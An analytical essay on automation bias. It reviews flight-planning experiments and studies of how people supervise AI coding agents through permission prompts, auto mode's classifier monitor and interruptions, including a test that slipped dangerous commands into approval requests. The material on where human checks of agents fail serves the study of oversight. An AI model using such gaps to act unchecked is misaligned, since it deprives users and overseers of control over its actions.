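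*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested how a computer's proposals affect professional planners. The researchers asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute an aircraft that had just taken off and had storms in its way. A map showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast. For each route, the computer worked out the best altitudes, the arrival time and the remaining fuel.

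Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the tool:

- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- **On request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic.** The pilot had both of these tools, and the computer also proposed a route at the start that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

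Each pilot planned the same four flights in the same order. The table shows how many pilots in each group worked out detailed routes of more than one kind, usually one on each side of the storm.

| Flight | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
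| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. In each group that received computer proposals, nine of the ten pilots chose the computer's route, which kept close to the storm. Of the ten who sketched their routes, two chose that route and six flew further north to leave more room.

Layton and colleagues attribute this difference to how the pilots got their routes. Those who sketched had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay north a little longer. To choose, they zoomed in and saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm, which led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with computer proposals, 18 looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Half of the automatic group never displayed the airways the aircraft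 would follow.

Drawing the route had therefore included a check that nobody had planned. A planner who draws her own route down a street may likewise remember the low bridge when she gets to it, but when the software draws the route, she has to decide to check for low bridges.

The computer's route was reasonable on this flight, so the pilots who took it did not make a mistake. They searched more narrowly, and many checked it only in outline, but they looked at fuel, time or weather before accepting it.

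### The flight with a poor proposal

Layton and colleagues chose the weather for the Cheyenne flight so that the computer would propose a poor route. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet higher than the aircraft could fly. The computer treated the forecast as certain. When set to avoid all turbulence and rain, it proposed a route to the east between two severe storms, which might grow and merge. A route to the west was better, and the computer proposed it if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

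Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who could request a route and one of the ten who had to sketch. Smith and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Suppose the design made no difference, and five of the 20 pilots in the automatic and sketching groups would have chosen the eastern route anyway. Dividing the 20 pilots at random into two groups of ten would still put at least four of those five in the automatic group about 15% of the time.

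The pilots who accepted the computer's poor route, which ran to the east, did some checking first. All 30 pilots looked at the storm radar, and nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the storm, more than in either of the other groups. Several of those who ended up with the eastern route had first produced a western one. They rejected it because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, then went back to the computer's route because they had thought of no other alternative. They judged the western route strictly but did not consider what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong.

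The count may exaggerate how widely the automatic group searched. These pilots started with an eastern route on screen, so they apparently had to draw only one more to count as having explored both sides, whereas those who sketched had to draw two. Even so, a pilot who only wanted to finish would not have made the effort to draw a second route.

Dzindolet and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of pilots exploring less after receiving a poor plan, but the counts for the Cheyenne flight show the opposite. Pilots with proposals did explore less on the Portland and Oakland flights, but there the computer's route was good. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that people accept bad plans to avoid the work of looking for better ones. In terms of the checking formula, these pilots put in the checking effort $c$, but their checks caught too few errors, so $d$ was low.

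Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, partly because one of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose the eastern route without having been shown a proposal. He picked whichever next point looked better and never compared whole routes. After comparing the two routes directly, he said in the debriefing that the western one was clearly preferable. A pilot from the automatic group who had accepted the eastern route also said, after comparing them, that he would prefer the western one.

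The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people press a button to save effort. In the automatic version, the route appeared without a request. Pilots in the on-request group could choose whether to use the route finder, and most probably did on the Portland flight, since nine of the ten ended up with its route. But it also found fuel-efficient routes, so they had a good reason to use it besides saving effort.

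### What the pilots lost by planning for themselves

On the Oakland flight, the smaller storm lay to the south, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in this group had not looked at the map of winds. In the other two groups, 19 of 20 pilots went north. On the Cheyenne flight, one pilot who sketched went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than he would have on the more reasonable western route.

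To weigh these losses against the danger of a poor proposal, an airline would need to know how often the computer makes one. In the experiment, 40% of pilots accepted the eastern route, but the experimenters had selected that flight because the computer would fail on it. Suppose the computer proposes a poor route on one flight in 50, and pilots respond as they did in the experiment. They would accept a poor route on 8 flights in every 1,000 with automatic proposals, and choose an equally poor one on 2 in every 1,000 if they had to sketch. Six additional dangerous routes per 1,000 flights could easily outweigh the fuel saved on the rest, though six additional late vans per 1,000 probably would not outweigh the fuel saved by a delivery firm.

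Sometimes there is no agreed answer to judge a choice against. On the Albuquerque flight, the northern route was slightly shorter, but the storm was moving northeast. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, which took about three more minutes and 2% more fuel but gave them a better chance of avoiding the storm. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. This small difference may be chance, and we can't say that the seven chose badly.

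The pilots liked the tool. One praised it by saying, "It's like delegating responsibility." The pilot may have meant only that it was convenient, but may also have felt less responsible for the result.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith draws on results from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots, but the pilots appear to be the same 30 as before, so only the dispatchers add new evidence. Smith concludes that a proposal made early in a person's own thinking can affect how she sees the situation as well as how she judges the alternatives, and that a poor proposal can strongly influence her to make a poor decision. This goes beyond the idea of automation bias as a shortcut to avoid thinking, because a proposal can also influence someone who keeps thinking.

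### Showing two plans instead of one

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should display the best route on each side of the storm and let the pilot choose. The pilot would get help finding efficient routes, which people did badly, but would still have to work out how the two differed. The planner's software could also offer two routes, one by the ring road and another through the town center. Comparing them would take her less effort than drawing her own, and if the town route went past the street market, the comparison might remind her of it.

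They also warned that people might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that a proposed route was poor. Another suggestion was an alert for any route that came too close to a developing problem. This could help with storms, which were already in the computer's data, but not with a market missing from that data.

Another easy test is to run the planning tool again with slightly different limits. On the Cheyenne flight, allowing light turbulence and rain moved the computer's route from one side of the storms to the other. A pilot who saw this could have concluded that the choice of side depended heavily on an assumption and deserved a closer look. But a second plan helps only if people judge both plans by the same standard, and some pilots who produced the western route by changing the limits then rejected it.

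Zhang (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, argues that many AI systems give a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision process, and that this contributes to inappropriate reliance. Zhang compared this design with continuous support, which assists people throughout the process, in a study of 32 professional pilots planning diversions in a realistic setting. Continuous support might preserve the useful side effect of sketching, provided that it leaves pilots to think about the next leg and doesn't just give them a finished plan one part at a time.

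### Matching missiles to missions

In military strike planning, a planner may have to match a limited supply of missiles to a list of missions, either one match at a time or with help from an automated aid. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed an experiment to test the hypothesis that people rely more on automation when they are short of time, as a way of coping with the extra workload. They created time pressure by changing the time requirements towards the end of the mission.

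People who use an automatic aid because time is short may not be avoiding effort. Suppose a planner has five minutes to match 20 missions. Matching by hand takes her 30 seconds per mission, and 92% of her matches are good. The aid matches all 20 at once, and 85% of its matches are good. By hand she would finish ten missions and get about nine good matches, while the aid would give her 17. She should use the aid even if she enjoys the work and isn't tired. To isolate the effect of effort, an experimenter would have to give people enough time to finish by hand.

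In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three ways of dividing a mission-planning task between a person and a computer. None was clearly best across the measures they used. They concluded that the choice should depend on costs and benefits, including how much an arrangement reduces workload and how well the person and computer perform together.

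The ranking of the arrangements depends on the standard used to judge them, so it is hard to accuse strike planners of an effort-saving bias. A commander who cares most about workload could reasonably choose a different arrangement from one who cares most about the quality of the matches. The comparison also examines which arrangement works better, so it does not show that planners press a button to save effort or fail to check what it produces.

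Researchers can't tell from a finished plan how the planner arrived at it. She may have accepted the computer's matches untouched, or tried a dozen changes and gone back to the original. *Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization* describes software that reconstructs the steps a person took with a planning tool. Its developers applied it to strike planning and to planning routes for astronauts on the moon, and found clear patterns of behavior in both. Such a record could show whether the planner opened the relevant data before accepting a plan and how many alternatives she tried. Layton and colleagues had their pilots think aloud, which helped because a record of steps doesn't capture what a person was thinking.

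### Planning for several unmanned vehicles

One person supervising several unmanned vehicles may have no practical way to plan every route by hand. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues call automated planners critical for this work because they plan paths and allocate resources faster than people can under time pressure. They add that these planners can be brittle when something unexpected happens, and that a human operator can help.

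When a tool produces a complete plan at one press, almost everyone will use the automatic mode, so using it doesn't show what they think about effort. The operator still decides when to ask for a new plan, what to change in it and when to overrule it. To decide well, she has to understand why the software chose its plan, which can be hard to see. Some designers therefore let her change how much weight the software gives to each goal. If she gives more weight to an urgent search and the vehicles' routes hardly change, she has learned something about the plan without working out another one herself.

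Even with only one vehicle, the better mode can depend on the task. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021), 20 people guided a robot through a homelike apartment, as a caregiver might when visiting someone remotely. In one mode, they steered with a mouse and the robot slowed down near obstacles. In the other, they clicked on a destination and the robot planned a path and drove there. People performed better with the automatic mode when the task was simple and with steering when it was complex. Workload and awareness of the surroundings followed the same pattern.

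The researchers assigned the modes, so the experiment does not show which one people would have chosen. It does suggest that someone who gets used to clicking on destinations during simple visits may keep doing so on a difficult one, where steering would work better. That would be an appraisal error if they had not noticed that steering now had the advantage.

Recent military proposals would give such planners a larger role. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents an interface for managing several unmanned aircraft from a fighter cockpit. In this concept, highly automated systems do much of the planning, while people set objectives and priorities and make decisions that require human judgment. A pilot flying a fighter has little attention to spare for comparing plans, so an interface that makes a poor plan easy to spot would matter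 more in a cockpit than in an office.

*Beyond Targeting*, by the Georgetown University research center CSET, examines AI tools for planning ammunition resupply to army units and for scheduling air operations. Staff now plan a day's flights over a 72-hour cycle. According to CSET, suitable tools could make both processes faster and more flexible with fewer people, while maintaining quality and human judgment. CSET studied the processes but did not observe staff using such tools. The pilots' experience is a reason to test the claim about judgment separately, because planners may now notice problems with a plan during some of the hours a tool would save.

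### Evidence from transport planners

Most research on complacency has used tasks quite unlike the planner's. The full title of *Automation and Complacency* mentions "a planning task in the transportation domain", but the task described is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a flight simulation in which people do several things at once. The 96 participants worked with automation that was 0%, 56.25%, 87.5% or 100% reliable. The researchers tracked participants' eye movements and recorded how many of the automation's failures they detected. The set-up closely resembles that of the 2019 eye-tracking experiment by Avril, Navarro and Cegarra, which also had 96 participants, so the two may report the same data.

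The paper usefully distinguishes automation that carries out an action from automation that simplifies information so that a person can choose, and it associates the second kind with planning. A one-press routing tool fits neither description exactly. It leaves the final decision to the planner, but only after making most of the choices that go into it.

*Automatisation de l'information et fiabilité* (Avril, 2020), a doctoral thesis on unreliable automation, comes closer to her work. Two of its three studies are simulated-flight experiments at four levels of reliability. The third is a qualitative study of road freight planning in which participants evaluated planning scenarios. Avril writes that almost no research on planning considers the reliability of automated information. For planning, the thesis treats reliability as the soundness of the information behind a plan, which suits a routing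 tool better than a count of missed alarms. A qualitative study can show what planners look for and what makes them suspicious, but not how often they would send out a bad route.

An experiment with working route planners could test whether they press the button to save effort and whether they check the route it produces. The researchers would add a few known faults to the software's data, such as leaving out a low bridge, and let planners choose each morning between drawing a route and pressing the button. On randomly chosen days, the software would hold back its route until the planner had named two streets she expected to cause trouble. If most planners still pressed the button when it saved them little work, saving effort would be a poor explanation for their choice. If they caught more missing bridges after naming the streets, without spending longer on the check, seeing the software's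 route first had probably been narrowing what they thought about. If they approved faulty routes without ever opening the map, that would show they had not checked them.

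## AI assistants and agents that can be left to run

The planner's routing software stops once it has produced a route. An AI agent, a language model that can act through other programs, could go on to book the vans, email the drivers and change tomorrow's schedule. A mistake could then take effect before the planner sees it, so when she checks matters as well as whether she checks.

A person using a chatbot that only answers questions decides whether to ask it and then whether to accept the answer, but with an agent she may have to decide hundreds of times during one task whether to check its work. Most of the evidence on how people handle this comes from programmers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller one in April 2026 in which 59% did.

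### Approving each step or letting the agent run

A programmer can write code herself or give the job to an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on her computer. If she uses an agent, she also chooses how closely to supervise it.

| Choice | What she does during the task | When she can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work herself | Writes the code | As she makes it |
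| Approve each step | Answers a request before each command or change to a file | Before the action |
| Allow some kinds of action permanently | Answers the remaining requests | Before the actions that still need approval |
| Approve everything automatically | Watches, does something else or leaves | During the task if she is watching, otherwise afterwards |

A programmer who approves each step a coding agent takes has already chosen the automatic mode, because the agent does the work and her approvals are checks on it. If she turns the approvals off, she no longer checks each step before it happens, but she may still watch the agent or read the finished code.

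Approving each step also means she can't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out. Like Osiurak's participants, she has to follow the tool step by step, but she can turn off the approval requests and keep using the tool, which they couldn't do.

Claude Code has long had a setting that skips all permission requests. In March 2026 Anthropic added "auto mode", in which another AI model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode from August 14 unless the user or an administrator had set another default. Users in auto mode may now have just kept the default, so records from before the change are better evidence of what people choose.

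### How repeated requests make checking tiring

Suppose a programmer's agent makes 200 requests in an afternoon, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly. Reading them all takes 50 minutes, which she can avoid with a single click. If one request in 1,000 would do harm and careful reading catches 80% of the harmful ones, she has to read an average of 1,250 requests, which takes more than five hours, to prevent one harm. That much work is well worth it to protect a customer database, but not a scratch file. She can't easily read only the dangerous requests, because she has to read a request to find out whether it is dangerous.

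A user who reads a permission request may still not learn much about what it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but allows whatever the script contains. The paper draws on 290 user reports, and in 80 of them, automatic approval had contributed to the trouble. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. People who report trouble are not typical users, so the count doesn't show how common such problems are.

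Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests, and its August post puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't reading the requests. If 99% of requests are harmless, someone who reads every one and never makes a mistake will approve 99% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. This may mean that people read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains much more to disagree with than a command to list some files.

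An experiment in the August post provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

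The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so people might read requests more carefully at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its new default. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and anyone reading the requests should have rejected most of them.

Fatigue would explain why testers rejected fewer commands later on, but so would learning, since someone who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

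The experiment compares auto mode with what people typically do when asked for approval, which may be very different from what they could do. It therefore doesn't show that someone who reads each request carefully should switch to auto mode. Anthropic wrote in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and that it does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

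Programmers report checking their agents' work unevenly. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This criterion is easy to meet, since it would include someone who routinely approves requests to read files but studies every deletion. Programmers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so ignorance of the risks doesn't explain this well. Perhaps heavy users of agents both hear about more problems and face more requests.

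Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants said they checked an agent's work depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may be a sign of fatigue. If an agent stops asking about a type of command after ten approvals, it may be relying on approvals the user gave without thinking.

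People could avoid repeated requests by writing rules in advance, but they may not foresee what to forbid. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants' rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than either approving each action or having an AI model review it. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

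### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. This suggests that people were not simply losing interest in what the agent did.

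Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A new user who approves each action rarely needs to interrupt, because she can reject an action before the agent takes it. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong. Similarly, a planner might no longer approve each stop on a route, but watch the map and call the driver when a van turns the wrong way.

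The two trends fit this account, but they would also fit less checking overall. The following example uses the rejection and interruption rates above, but its other figures are invented. Suppose each user has 100 turns, and a user who approves actions by hand gets three requests per turn.

| | Approves each action | Approves everything automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rejected | 9 of 300 | None |
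| Turns interrupted | 5 | 9 |
| Times she objected | 14 | 9 |

The second user interrupts almost twice as often but objects less often in total. She may be missing mistakes that the first user catches, or the agent may be making fewer because she gives it clearer instructions. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the mistakes each user misses.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than checking its work. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work.

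The rise may not show how a typical user changes with practice, because the most experienced users were an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked supervising an agent had probably given up long before that. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting.

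Even these heavy users left full automatic approval off in more than half of their sessions. This counts against the idea that people simply choose the easiest option, although many users had chosen something between manual and fully automatic approval. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point skipped all approval requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests turned off.

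How well interrupting substitutes for approving depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Programmers can test code and restore an earlier version, so catching a bad change a minute late may do little harm, but an email to 40 drivers can't be taken back. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, though Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom. In more than half of the answers, developers wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

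In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the freedom developers gave an agent varied much more between developers than between activities. People who weigh the stakes each time should give an agent more freedom on some kinds of work than on others, so these developers may have relied more on personal habit than on judging each job. However, developers with different employers and projects also face different stakes, which could explain some of the variation.

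### Changing the level of control during a chess game

Usage records don't show what people were thinking when they handed over control. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) asked eight members of a chess club to explain such choices after a game. Each player shared the white pieces with an AI partner of intermediate strength. For every move, the "brain" named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" then chose the move. The player picked a role before each move, and the AI took the other.

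Leaving out opening moves and positions that were already won or lost, players made 381 choices, 192 for hand and 189 for brain. They changed roles 133 times. In interviews, they said they often played the hand when they had many options or didn't know what to do, because the AI narrowed the choice and saved them effort. They preferred the brain when they needed to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder.

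So the same person wanted to save effort on one move and keep control on the next, depending on the risk. The experiment doesn't show which motive is stronger, because neither role gave the player full control or let the AI do all the work. It also doesn't test whether people check the AI's moves, because a player in the brain role could not take them back.

Players changed roles in slightly more delicate positions, and their moves at those points were slightly worse, by about a tenth of a pawn as scored by a chess program. Changing roles may not have caused the worse moves, because delicate positions are harder to play. The statistical tests also treated hundreds of moves by eight people as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

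Only three of the eight players used the roles the way they had said they would before the game, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people describe how they supervise an agent.

### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but many people say 20.

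In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
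| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, when they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers on all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot only about half the time, so they had no overwhelming urge to avoid the work. When they did consult it and its answer was wrong, they followed it four times out of five. Checking would often have been easy. For example, one wrong answer was that a pen cost 20 cents, but the notebook alone would then have cost $2.20, which was the price given for both together.

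The figure of 79.8% overstates how much unchecked acceptance the chatbot caused. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to reach on their own. Someone who concluded on her own that the pen cost 20 cents, then saw the chatbot give the same answer, would count as having surrendered. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

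People with the chatbot still did slightly better overall, at about 51%, even though it was wrong half the time. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who worked alone. A related study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they earn more for accuracy.

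In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without a limit. The limit should have increased use if people turn to a chatbot to cope with a shortage of time, but typing a question also takes time, so the chatbot may not have seemed much faster.

In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed more of the right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

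The money may have made checking worth the effort, as in the maze experiments, and the feedback may have shown people that the chatbot was unreliable. The experiment combined the two, so it can't show how much each contributed. People who received both still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave argue that surrender is more than saving effort, because people treat a fluent, confident answer as authoritative. Their data offer some support. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. People who trusted AI more consulted it more and followed more of its wrong answers. This suggests that effort has more influence on whether people consult the chatbot, while trust has more influence on whether they check its answers. But when Shaw and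 Nave combined all their experiments, people who enjoyed thinking did reject wrong answers more often, so effort seems to matter for checking too.

Evidence from ordinary work is less direct. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI tools at work. According to a summary in Campus Technology (2025), workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

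The survey relies on people's own accounts of how hard they thought, and no one tested whether the AI's output was right. If confident users had found the AI reliable for a particular job, checking it less may have been sensible. Some may also have been unaware of how little they were checking. Still, trust and self-confidence predicted whether people ran the juice plant automatically, and the survey links them to what people do with a machine's output after choosing to use it.

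### What carries over from older automation

People who worked with older machines could learn what each machine did well. This is harder with a language model, because it answers questions about tax, medicine and bridge heights, and its accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on the others. A planner who finds a chatbot reliable on addresses may trust it on bridge heights without having tested it. The chatbot's reliability can also change overnight when the company replaces the model behind it, so a planner who found in spring that it got addresses wrong may still be checking every address long after the problem is gone.

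In the gauge experiments, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. Users of AI assistants and agents may not get the same benefit. The gauge's pointer visibly moved when the automation failed, but a chatbot's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so users may not notice when its reliability changes.

A human adviser often hesitates or admits that a question is outside her field, which is a useful sign that the answer needs checking. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI sounds confident on almost any subject. If this is why people accept wrong answers, making the answers easier to verify will only partly solve the problem. Shaw and Nave did not vary how confident the chatbot sounded, so their experiments don't test this directly. An experiment could do so by giving people the same wrong answer in a confident and a hesitant version,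 each equally easy to verify.

Agents can also pause their own work to ask questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. A well-timed question shows the user where a decision is needed and spares her from watching constantly. But she may come to assume that no question means no problem, and an agent that misunderstands a task without being uncertain about it won't ask. People who relied on an alarm similarly missed the faults that didn't set it off.
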